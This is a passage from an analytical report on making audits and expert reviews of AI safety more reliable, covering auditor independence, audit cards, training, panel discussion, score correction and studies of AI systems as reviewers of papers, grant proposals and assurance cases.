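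To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but their summary doesn't choose one. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for central payment when it is combined with random assignment and backchecks.

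They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Duflo and colleagues say the board decides who can perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. But as of 2013 they knew of no reform anywhere, including the law that created the board, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. An AI version would probably have the same weakness if companies still chose and paid their auditors. Gujarat's regulator could also revoke certification, but that threat had little effect while nobody repeated the auditors' measurements.

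### What audit cards would disclose

Readers can't tell why two audits differ if the reports leave out how the auditors worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of facts to publish with every evaluation. Auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report on six topics:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
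- what they evaluated and for what purpose, when the result will become out of date, and whether anyone will repeat the evaluation
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these topics and the three general principles, giving 2 for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well for describing what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly for describing access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

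Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and only 3 gave any about selection and payment. None covered either topic fully. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, so readers can guess who paid. But the reports by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, both outside evaluators, also scored 0 on selection and payment, so their readers couldn't check for the conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat.

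A full audit card doesn't mean that an audit was good, because an auditor who states that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that topic. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including regulations, company policies and voluntary standards, and found that most lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

### Repeating part of an audit

Audit cards and assurance levels can help explain why two audits disagree, but someone still has to carry out the second audit. An oversight body could do this by repeating a random sample of the first auditor's work, as Gujarat's backcheckers did.

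Repeating whole audits would give little data. The latest AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and a 20% sample of nine is about two audits a year. Sampling individual findings would work better. Suppose each audit contains 60 findings, and a second auditor independently judges 12 of them, chosen at random. Auditing nine companies would then produce 108 pairs of judgements. If the auditors agreed on 80% of the findings judged twice, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 72% to 88%, or somewhat wider because findings about the same company are related.

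Both auditors would have to examine the same version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, so a ten-day gap like the one in Gujarat might be too long. The company could preserve a copy of the model and the relevant records for the second auditor.

The sample should include safeguards the first auditor approved as well as those they criticised, because rechecking only the criticisms could show that the auditor was too harsh but not that they had missed a flaw. Checking 12 findings would also expose far fewer of a company's secrets than repeating the whole audit, so companies might be more willing to allow it.

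## Experiments on training, criteria and discussion

Re-inspection can show how often two auditors disagree, but it doesn't make them agree more. Funders, conferences and researchers have tried to reduce disagreement by training reviewers, splitting the overall score into parts, having panels discuss their scores, sending reviewers feedback and adjusting the scores afterwards. Any of these could make the scores more accurate, or only more alike. To find out which, researchers have to compare the scores with a known right answer or, if there isn't one, with a second panel's scores.

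### An 11-minute training video

Two reviewers can have the same opinion of a proposal and still score it differently, because they interpret the numbers differently. The scale used by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and a 5 means "good". A professor who is used to failing any essay below 60% might give a 5 to a proposal they consider bad.

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested whether a short video could correct this. They recruited 75 public health professors and showed the video to a randomly chosen group of them. It explained what each score means, defined minor, moderate and major weaknesses, and showed how small differences in scores affect funding. It also included several short summaries for viewers to score, followed by the correct answers.

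All the professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals, such as a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses. The descriptions came from NIH's definitions of its scores, so each had a correct score. Professors who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. The ICC was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Both groups did well on the best proposal, but the untrained professors scored the weaker ones too favourably.

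Experience did not replace training. The professors who had reviewed grants before, on 19 panels on average, said they knew the scale better than the novices did, but they were no more accurate.

The video therefore improved both agreement and accuracy, but on a very easy task. The professors read no proposals and only had to match NIH's phrases to numbers from memory. The right answers (2, 4, 5 and 7) were far enough apart to favour a high ICC. The descriptions also stated whether a weakness was minor or major, which real reviewers have to decide for themselves. Sattler and colleagues say their results probably reflect a best case. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ICCs overlap widely (0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96).

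*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which a self-taught course helped reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement appeared to be short-lived. Reviewers who attended a workshop instead did not improve significantly.

### Practising on the same documents

Calibration brings raters to a common standard before they score. Trainers explain the scale and may also have all the raters judge the same example and compare their answers. Germany's pension insurers do this with physicians who review medical experts' reports on whether people can work, a task that resembles judging an audit report. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a two-day course for 19 physicians. They all assessed the same two reports, then met in groups of about ten to compare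 their judgements with answers an expert panel had prepared. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* describes a later three-day version in which groups of up to 12 practised on medical reports.

Practice of this kind can reveal differences that a video would not. Two auditors may both know the definition of a serious flaw but not discover that they apply it differently until they read the same report. King County's joint inspections worked similarly, using real kitchens as examples.

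But trainees also learn any mistakes in the prepared answers. If the experts who wrote the answers underestimate a risk, trainees will learn to underestimate it too, and they will still score well on a test marked against the same answers. A safer test would be to insert known errors into some reports and count how many the trained reviewers find.

The practice documents should probably contain flaws. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that experienced reviewers were fairly consistent with each other, and with their own scores two weeks apart, when a proposal had no weaknesses, but less consistent when it had some. The study suggests that reviewers first score practice examples and discuss their differences, but it did not test this.

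The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had spent 90 minutes on calibration and still agreed poorly. No uncalibrated group rated the same answers, so it is unclear whether the session improved their agreement.

### Separate scores and the halo effect

Scoring each part of a document separately shows where reviewers disagree, but only if they judge each part on its own merits. Often one strong impression influences every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. An assessor who admires a company's test design may also rate its security and oversight too generously.

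Because of the halo effect, five scores from one reviewer contain less information than they seem to. Suppose the error in each score has a variance of 3, of which 2 comes from the reviewer's general impression and 1 is specific to the criterion. Averaging the five scores leaves an error variance of 2 + 1/5, or 2.2. If all the error were specific to each criterion, the variance would fall to 3/5, or 0.6.

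An organiser can look for a halo effect by comparing correlations. If one reviewer's scores for security and oversight correlate more strongly than two reviewers' scores for security do, a general impression of each document is a likely cause. Reviewers might weaken the effect by scoring security in every document before they score oversight.

Separate scores can also show which judgments an influence affects. In the simulated grant review, women reviewers gave proposals with weaknesses better scores than men did, but only for innovation. Proposals from women investigators got better overall scores, although their scores on the individual criteria were no different, so the overall score reflected something the criteria did not capture. These are exploratory results from one experiment.

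In 2025 NIH regrouped its five review criteria (significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment) into three factors, as its *Simplified Peer Review Framework* explains. Reviewers now give numerical scores for the first two factors, the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility. For the third, they judge only whether the investigators and their resources are sufficient. NIH wanted to simplify reviewing and reduce the influence of reputation.

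The change stops reviewers from giving a famous investigator a separate high score, but it may not remove the halo effect. Reviewers still know who the investigator is, and they still consider all three factors when they give the overall impact score. They could also rate a famous investigator's methods more generously, which would move the same bias into another score.

NIH does not appear to have published a study of whether reviewers agree more under the new criteria. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents video excerpts from interviews with panel chairs, which can show whether the chairs like the system but not whether two panels would give the same scores. A before-and-after comparison of scores would also be hard to interpret, because NIH made emergency changes to peer review during the same period. In addition, NIH's *Progress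 on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) describes staff briefing all reviewers and commenting on their critiques before meetings, which alone could affect agreement. A clearer test would give the same applications to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one using the old criteria and one using the new.

### Four panels that discussed the same applications

Discussion lets reviewers correct misunderstandings and share what they know, but it can also lead them to adopt the view of whoever speaks first or most confidently. Their scores move closer together in both cases, so we can't tell which happened from one panel's scores.

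Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, therefore set up four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers and 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed. Three reviewers on a panel scored each application before the meeting. As at NIH, each panel then discussed only the half with the best initial scores. The three reviewers then announced their final scores, and the other members scored privately.

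The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage. The figures for agreement within a panel are averages over the four panels.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores shrank from about 1.9 points to about 0.9. But discussion did not make different panels agree with one another. One application got average first scores of 2.3, 2.3 and 3.0 from three panels. After discussion, the same panels gave it about 2.1, 2.6 and 5.0.

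Part of the agreement among whole panels comes from the rules. NIH expects members who did not review an application to score within the range that the three reviewers announce, or to tell the panel if they go outside it. These rules can't explain why the three reviewers moved closer together.

Recordings of the meetings suggest how panels developed their own standards. Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which reviewers justified their scores or challenged someone else's. In one meeting, all three reviewers initially gave an application a 4, on a scale where lower scores are better. The chair said that they had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was a very favorable score, and all three changed to a 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3.

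Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a correlation of 0.94 between how long a panel spent on such exchanges and how much its scores converged. With only four panels, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. Carnes and Pier suggest teaching chairs about these local standards so that panels stay closer to the official scale.

The experiment is weaker evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points. But panels discussed only applications with good first scores, so the first scores in this comparison could not differ much. If we include first scores from panels that dropped an application, the average gap was already about 1.3 points before discussion, though this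 covers more panels per application. The safest conclusion is that discussion produced agreement within each panel, with no sign that it did so between panels.

Discussion also did not make scores more reliable in a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, cited by Pier and colleagues. The experiment randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both the same 65 applications. Discussion may not change many funding decisions either. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

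*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder's first review round, which included patients and other non-scientists as reviewers. Reviewers appeared to agree more after discussion, and only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after the earlier phase. The later phase therefore changed the ranking, but the study doesn't show that the new ranking was better, because no second panel repeated the process.

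Discussing a safety case would still be useful if one assessor had found a flaw that the others had missed. But agreement reached through discussion is not independent support for the verdict. An organiser who keeps the scores from before the meeting can report how much the members disagreed at that point.

### Discussion without a forced consensus

The IDEA protocol tries to keep the exchange of information while limiting the pressure to conform. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, which researchers have also suggested for grading safety frameworks. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe how the repliCATS project used it to predict whether published findings in the social sciences would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give the same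 result. A group usually has four to seven members and a facilitator, and works through four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each member reads the claim and the paper alone. They give a lowest plausible probability that the finding will replicate, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate, and write down their reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The members see everyone's estimates and reasons without names attached. They question one another's evidence, and the facilitator prompts them to consider how they might be wrong.
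3. **Estimate.** Each member privately gives a new set of probabilities.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine these with a formula, such as an average. Some formulas give more weight to members who show signs of being good forecasters, for instance by offering a wider range of reasons.

The group's answer is the average of its members' final best estimates, so nobody has to accept a group verdict. If five members' estimates are 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the answer is 56%. The organisers can also report how far apart the estimates were.

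The protocol's developers tested it on 25 claims, mostly from psychology, that other researchers had already tried to replicate (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*). Five groups of five people assessed every claim, with about 15 minutes per claim for private work and 15 for discussion. The facilitators did not know the outcomes. When the organisers combined all the estimates for each claim, 84% of the combined estimates were on the correct side of 50%. The area under the curve was 0.94, which means that about 94% of the time, a randomly chosen claim that replicated would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen claim that did not.

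This is evidence of accuracy, which studies of grant panels can rarely provide because nobody knows the right scores. But the 84% represents 21 of 25 claims, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 94%. Fraser and colleagues also warn that many participants were psychologists, who may have had an advantage with these claims, and that some participants may have known the published outcomes. The organisers had excluded ten claims that had received media attention and told participants to stay out of the discussion if they were confident they knew the answer.

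The result doesn't establish that discussion was responsible. In another project, ordinary surveys of experts who didn't talk to one another correctly predicted 86% of 21 replications. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the projects used different claims, but the second shows that experts can reach high accuracy without discussion.

Accuracy rates can mislead in the same way as raw agreement. In a study of 18 economics experiments, forecasts were right 61% of the time, but 61% of the experiments replicated, so someone who predicted success every time would have done equally well. Experts can also be wrong together. When researchers asked experts to forecast five replications in cancer biology, 73% of the forecasts favoured success, but none of the five succeeded.

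Five groups judged the same 25 claims, so an analyst could use the public data to calculate the ICC between groups before and after discussion. That measure of agreement would show whether IDEA avoids the problem in Pier's experiment, where each panel settled on its own standard.

Wintle and colleagues found that participants who gave a wider range of reasons made more accurate predictions. Even panels that don't adopt the whole protocol could ask for written reasons before discussion. This would let an organiser see who had considered only one kind of evidence, though it would not necessarily make anyone think more broadly.

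*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes using the protocol to review papers. The evidence for its accuracy applies best to questions whose answers someone can later check. For example, assessors of a safety case could estimate the probability that outside testers will get around a safeguard within 40 hours, then compare their estimates with the result. The question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable has no checkable answer, and averaging opinions on it can hide differences in the assessors' standards.

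### Feedback to reviewers

Feedback costs much less than a meeting. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, with 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation scoring real applications from 1 to 10. A randomly chosen group received two reports comparing each reviewer's average score, spread of scores and eligibility decisions with those of the whole committee. The second report arrived before the deadline, so reviewers could still change their reviews. The other group received one report with general information about the committee's scores.

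Individual feedback did not make reviewers agree more than general feedback did. Between 2017 and 2018, the average gap between two reviewers' scores fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In each group, only about half of the pairs gave scores within one point of each other. Agreement about whether applications were eligible rose from 86% to 93% with general feedback and barely changed with individual feedback. Hesselberg and colleagues suspect that this result was due to chance.

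The reports may have addressed the wrong problem, because they told reviewers whether they were harsh or lenient but not how to interpret the criteria or what they had overlooked in an application. If most disagreement is about particular applications, a reviewer whose average score matches the committee's can still disagree with colleagues about almost every application. However, the trial was small, and it can't show whether feedback is better than none because both groups received some.

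*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, in which the machine learning conference ICLR randomly chose half of its 2025 reviews to receive feedback from an AI system. The system read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

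| | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews updated | 26.6%* | 9.4% |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3%** | 30.8% |

\* Of the 18,946 reviews that actually received feedback.
\*\* Papers with at least one review selected for feedback.

Feedback made reviews longer and probably clearer. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The revised reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the average review. The differences in acceptance rates and average score changes were not statistically significant.

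Thakkar and colleagues do not report whether feedback made reviewers agree more. They could find out, because the organisers randomly assigned a third of the papers to have feedback on every review and another third to have none. If feedback improved agreement, the scores for each paper should be closer together in the first group than in the second. A large effect seems unlikely because average scores barely changed, but harsh and lenient reviewers could have moved towards each other without changing the average.

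Clearer reviews would be useful for audits even if agreement stayed the same. A company can act on a specific objection, and a second assessor can check it.

### Correcting for severity

Organisers can also adjust reviewers' scores instead of trying to change how they score. Suppose reviewer A gives two safety cases a 4 and a 6, and reviewer B gives the same two a 6 and an 8. B appears to be two points more lenient. If A then gives a third case a 7 and B gives a fourth an 8, the fourth has the higher score. Subtracting two points from B's score lowers it to a 6, which puts the fourth case below the third.

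The correction is uncertain. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an estimate of the difference between two assessors based on two shared cases has a standard error of 1.5 points. With 18 shared cases, the standard error would be 0.5 points. Bayesian methods allow for this by making a smaller correction when there is less evidence. If real differences between assessors also typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, such a method would subtract only one point from B's score, and the third and fourth cases would tie at 7.

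Whole panels can differ too. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* considers a Bayesian ranking as an alternative to the meetings in which reviewers for a European Union research programme agree on a score. The programme's mathematics panel was more reluctant than the others to give high scores, so comparing raw scores across subjects would have been unfair. But unless another panel judged some of the same proposals, the mathematics proposals may simply have been weaker.

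Correcting scores for severity helps more when severity accounts for more of the disagreement. At NeurIPS in 2014, removing differences in severity would have raised the reliability of a single reviewer only from about 0.46 to 0.50. In Pier's experiment, the panels' average first scores were all between 3.3 and 3.6, so correcting for harsh panels would have changed very little. A correction could have helped much more with the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries and disclaimers, which differed mainly in severity. An organiser should therefore estimate severity before deciding whether to correct for it.

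A correction also makes no one's judgement better. It improves rankings, but it can't determine whether A or B applies the right pass mark.

### What a gain in reliability would save

Training is worthwhile if it sufficiently reduces the number of reviewers a panel needs. The reliability of a single grant reviewer is often about 0.2. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites studies that found 0.19 to 0.23, though it also mentions two with much higher agreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if each reviewer's reliability is 0.2, a panel needs 16 reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. If training raised each reviewer's reliability to 0.4, six would be enough.

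This gain is an assumption, so the table also includes smaller gains. Its figures are based on an assumed eight hours per assessment and three eight-hour days of training per person, the same length as the later German course.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.8 | Total hours, 5 safety cases | Total hours, 20 safety cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20, untrained | 16 | 640 | 2,560 |
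| 0.20, trained without effect | 16 | 1,024 | 2,944 |
| 0.25, trained | 12 | 768 | 2,208 |
| 0.30, trained | 10 | 640 | 1,840 |
| 0.40, trained | 6 | 384 | 1,104 |

Training saves time on five safety cases only if it raises reliability above about 0.3, but on 20 cases a rise to 0.25 is enough. Short training, like the 11-minute video, would take almost no time, but it would probably improve reliability less for judgements that depend on more than understanding the scale.

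None of these experiments showed reliability doubling when reviewers assessed real documents. At the Norwegian foundation, the reliability of one reviewer rose from about 0.14 to 0.20 between the two years, but the trial did not identify the cause.

Whether training lets a panel use fewer reviewers also depends on why agreement improves. Suppose that actual quality accounts for 20% of the variance in one reviewer's scores, both before and after training, and that training raises reliability to 0.4 only by teaching everyone the same error. Six trained reviewers and 16 untrained ones would both reach a reliability of 0.8. But quality would account for 80% of the variance in the untrained panel's average score and only 40% in the trained panel's, so the trained panel would be much less accurate.

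### What comes from outside AI safety

None of these experiments tested a procedure on safety cases, company risk reports or third-party audits. The evidence on training, discussion and individual feedback comes from grant review, and that on IDEA comes from predicting whether studies will replicate. The ICLR trial is the closest to AI safety review, because the conference also publishes AI safety papers, but Thakkar and colleagues give no separate results for those papers.

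Panels in AI safety have used some of the same procedures without testing them. The psychiatrists went through calibration and used separate criteria. SaferAI's graders score company frameworks on 65 criteria, and the six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote down their doubts alone before discussing them. None of these projects had a comparison group that worked without the procedure, so the results can't show what difference it made.

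Some procedures should transfer more easily than others. Any panel that uses a numerical scale can misunderstand it, so explaining the scale with examples is a reasonable precaution. The calculation for severity correction works for any subject, but it requires assessors to assess some of the same cases, which confidentiality often prevents. Calibration is harder to transfer because it requires example documents with defensible answers, and experts still disagree about what an adequate safety case contains.

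An organiser could avoid the confidentiality problem by using old safety cases that companies have published. They could train a random half of 12 assessors, then have all 12 independently score the same ten cases. With so few cases, the experiment could detect only a large improvement. Adding known flaws to some cases would also show whether the trained assessors noticed more problems or had only learned to give similar scores.

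## AI systems as additional reviewers

A panel may need 16 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8, and few organisations can find that many experts. AI systems could supply extra reviews cheaply, but these reviews would make the panel more accurate only if the systems' errors differ from the human reviewers' errors and from one another's. If the errors are shared, the scores would become more uniform but no more accurate.

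### How 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews

The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the original peer reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts that the human reviewers had seen. The models could open supplementary files, read code and search the web, but could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

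Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant. For those that were at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

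| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best humans, but more of their correct points were important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in fully positive criticisms is statistically significant. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews contained about nine on average. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers by forcing them to leave out minor points. But when Kim and colleagues let a later model, GPT-5.4, raise up to 15, the share of fully positive criticisms did not fall, although an AI system judged those criticisms. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, which could have biased their judgements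 in either direction.

### Agreement between scientists and between AI judges

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged all 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Gwet's AC1 was 0.82 but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, because they considered most criticisms correct. By specific agreement, 92% of their "correct" verdicts matched, but only 36% of their "incorrect" verdicts did. They agreed about significance 59.9% of the time.

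Kim and colleagues then asked three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the same 908 criticisms rather than write reviews of their own. The table shows how often different judges gave a criticism the same significance rating.

| Judges compared | Same rating | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two scientists | 59.9% | 0.44 |
| A scientist and an AI system | 54.0–64.5% | 0.43–0.55 |
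| Two AI systems | 85.3–89.3% | 0.83–0.88 |

An AI system agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did, so adding one AI judge to a panel could be useful, but a second would mostly repeat the first one's judgments.

The AI systems seem to share a standard of significance that the scientists don't. If they agreed with one another only because they judged the same thing as the scientists with less random error, they should agree with the scientists more than the scientists agree with each other. If AC1 behaved like a correlation, that agreement would be about √(0.44 × 0.85), or 0.61, but the actual average is 0.49. This calculation is rough because AC1 isn't a correlation. Kim and colleagues have no direct evidence about which standard is closer to the truth.

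Some of the AI systems' agreement may come from shared errors. Kim and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's 54 mistakes about correctness, and in 41 of them it had rejected a criticism that both scientists accepted. It typically dismissed the whole criticism because the paper dealt with part of the problem. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper to report its sample sizes consistently, and GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually reported them. A judge with this habit could dismiss a sound objection to a safety case because the company had partly answered it. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the other two models make the same mistake, but if they do, a majority vote among the three would not correct it.

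### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for noticing statistical and methodological problems. The AI reviewers also did checks that people often skip for lack of time. GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who judged this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code.

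The most common complaint was that AI reviewers were unfamiliar with a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal. AI reviewers also made excessive demands and sometimes overlooked what a paper contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it.

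About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no match in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. But a single AI reviewer raised only 36% of the fully positive human criticisms on average, and all three together raised 59%. Two reviewers who each had an independent 36% chance of noticing a problem would also have found 59%, and three would have found 74%. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason for this shortfall, because any group of reviewers will overlap on the flaws that are easier to spot.

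Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans. These figures exaggerate the difference because AI reviews had about half as many criticisms as human reviews, so each match made up a larger share of the pairs. After adjusting for length, an AI reviewer's criticism had roughly three times as many matches in another AI review as a human's had in another human review.

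Kim and colleagues simulated panels with different mixtures of human and AI reviewers for 53 papers. Panels of three humans produced an average of 3.9 fully positive criticisms that only one panel member raised. Panels of two humans and one AI reviewer also averaged 3.9, with fewer poor criticisms, while panels of three AI reviewers averaged only 1.8. This count disadvantages the AI panels because it excludes any important flaw that more than one reviewer noticed. Counting every fully positive criticism, including duplicates, gives 7.5 for three AI reviewers and 11.2 for three humans, though the humans had no limit on how many they could raise.

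### Grant proposals with planted flaws

Comparing AI reviews with human ones can't reveal flaws that both missed. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by planting flaws. They took six real proposals to a British research funder and created versions with 42 different flaws, such as inflated budgets or missing key staff. To test whether reviewers noticed when a proposal didn't fit the funding call, they changed the call rather than the proposal.

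GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, reviewed the proposals in three ways. It read the whole proposal at once, reviewed it section by section, or acted as a "council" of five personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. The personas ranked one another's reviews before a chair, also played by the model, wrote the final one. Three other AI models then decided by majority vote whether each review had identified the planted flaw.

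The AI reviews identified only 21% of the flaws, counting partial identifications as half. The table counts only full identifications.

| Planted flaw | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
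| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Thorne and colleagues suggest that clarity flaws went unnoticed because the model infers the meaning of unexplained terms instead of flagging them. No review in any of the three set-ups flagged the changes to acronyms. In a safety case, this could be dangerous, because a reviewer that infers what an undefined term means may approve a claim the company never made.

One model playing five roles was not equivalent to five independent reviewers. The ICC for repeated runs was 0.11 for this council and 0.14 when the model read the whole proposal. The average score of five independent reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.14, would have a reliability of 0.45. This comparison isn't exact because the council's chair gave a new score instead of averaging the members' scores. The council also cost much more to run than the whole-proposal reading and was no better at finding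 flaws.

Reviewing section by section raised the ICC to 0.50. At that level, averaging four runs would give a reliability of 0.8, and an organiser can rerun an AI reviewer at will. But more runs won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, such as overlooking unexplained acronyms.

These results come from one model family and six proposals from one university, and stronger models might find more flaws. Thorne and colleagues also didn't ask human reviewers to look for the same flaws, so it is unclear how much better people would have done.

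### AI scores and expert scores from 1994

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared AI scores with the scores that experts gave to 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications in 1994. Six models, all small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, scored each application five times. Their average scores had a mean correlation of only 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with one another's. Expert panels' scores correlated with one another at 0.62, although only 26 applications had been scored by two panels.

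Noise in the experts' scores can't explain such a weak result. If the panels had a reliability of 0.62, a perfect measure of what they were judging would correlate with their scores at √0.62, or about 0.79. The models also did about as well with only an application's title and summary as with the full text, so Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses".

The expert scores are also an imperfect standard. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold's 1997 analysis of the same applications found that women had to be considerably more productive than men to get comparable scores. The models received the applications with applicants' personal information removed, so a model that judged fairly would have disagreed with biased experts. It would also have lacked information that the experts could legitimately use, since one of the three criteria was the applicant's competence.

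Sandström and Thelwall describe how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a research funder, uses AI scores to screen proposals. Two experts briefly check the proposals with the lowest scores, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both consider it weak. All other proposals get a full review, so the AI system can't reject or approve anything alone.

### AI reviews of assurance cases

Safety cases are one type of assurance case; other types argue that a system is secure or reliable. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four published assurance cases. Three were safety cases, for a drug infusion pump and two car systems, and one was a security case for messaging software. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked whether each argument was understandable, correctly structured, clearly expressed and convincing.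 Together they produced 960 reviews.

A single co-author judged the reviews, rating each from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was, after agreeing on guidelines with a senior colleague. When the models were given step-by-step instructions, their average ratings for informativeness were mostly between 1 and 2, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. All the models sometimes invented things, such as parts of the argument that didn't exist. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

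These ratings show that the reviews were readable and specific, but not how many flaws the models missed. Yu and colleagues say that no public set of correct answers exists, but they knew that some of the assurance cases contained duplicate labels and unsupported claims, and they could have counted how often the models detected them. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 identified that the infusion pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. This was useful, but detecting missing evidence is easier than judging whether a test result is good enough.

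The models also scored the assurance cases themselves, but they hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. However, even good reviewers could have had a low kappa, because there were only four assurance cases and their average scores were all fairly close to 3 out of 5. Low agreement also doesn't mean that the models contributed different insights, because random scores would also produce a low kappa.

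### AI reviewers trained on AI-written reviews

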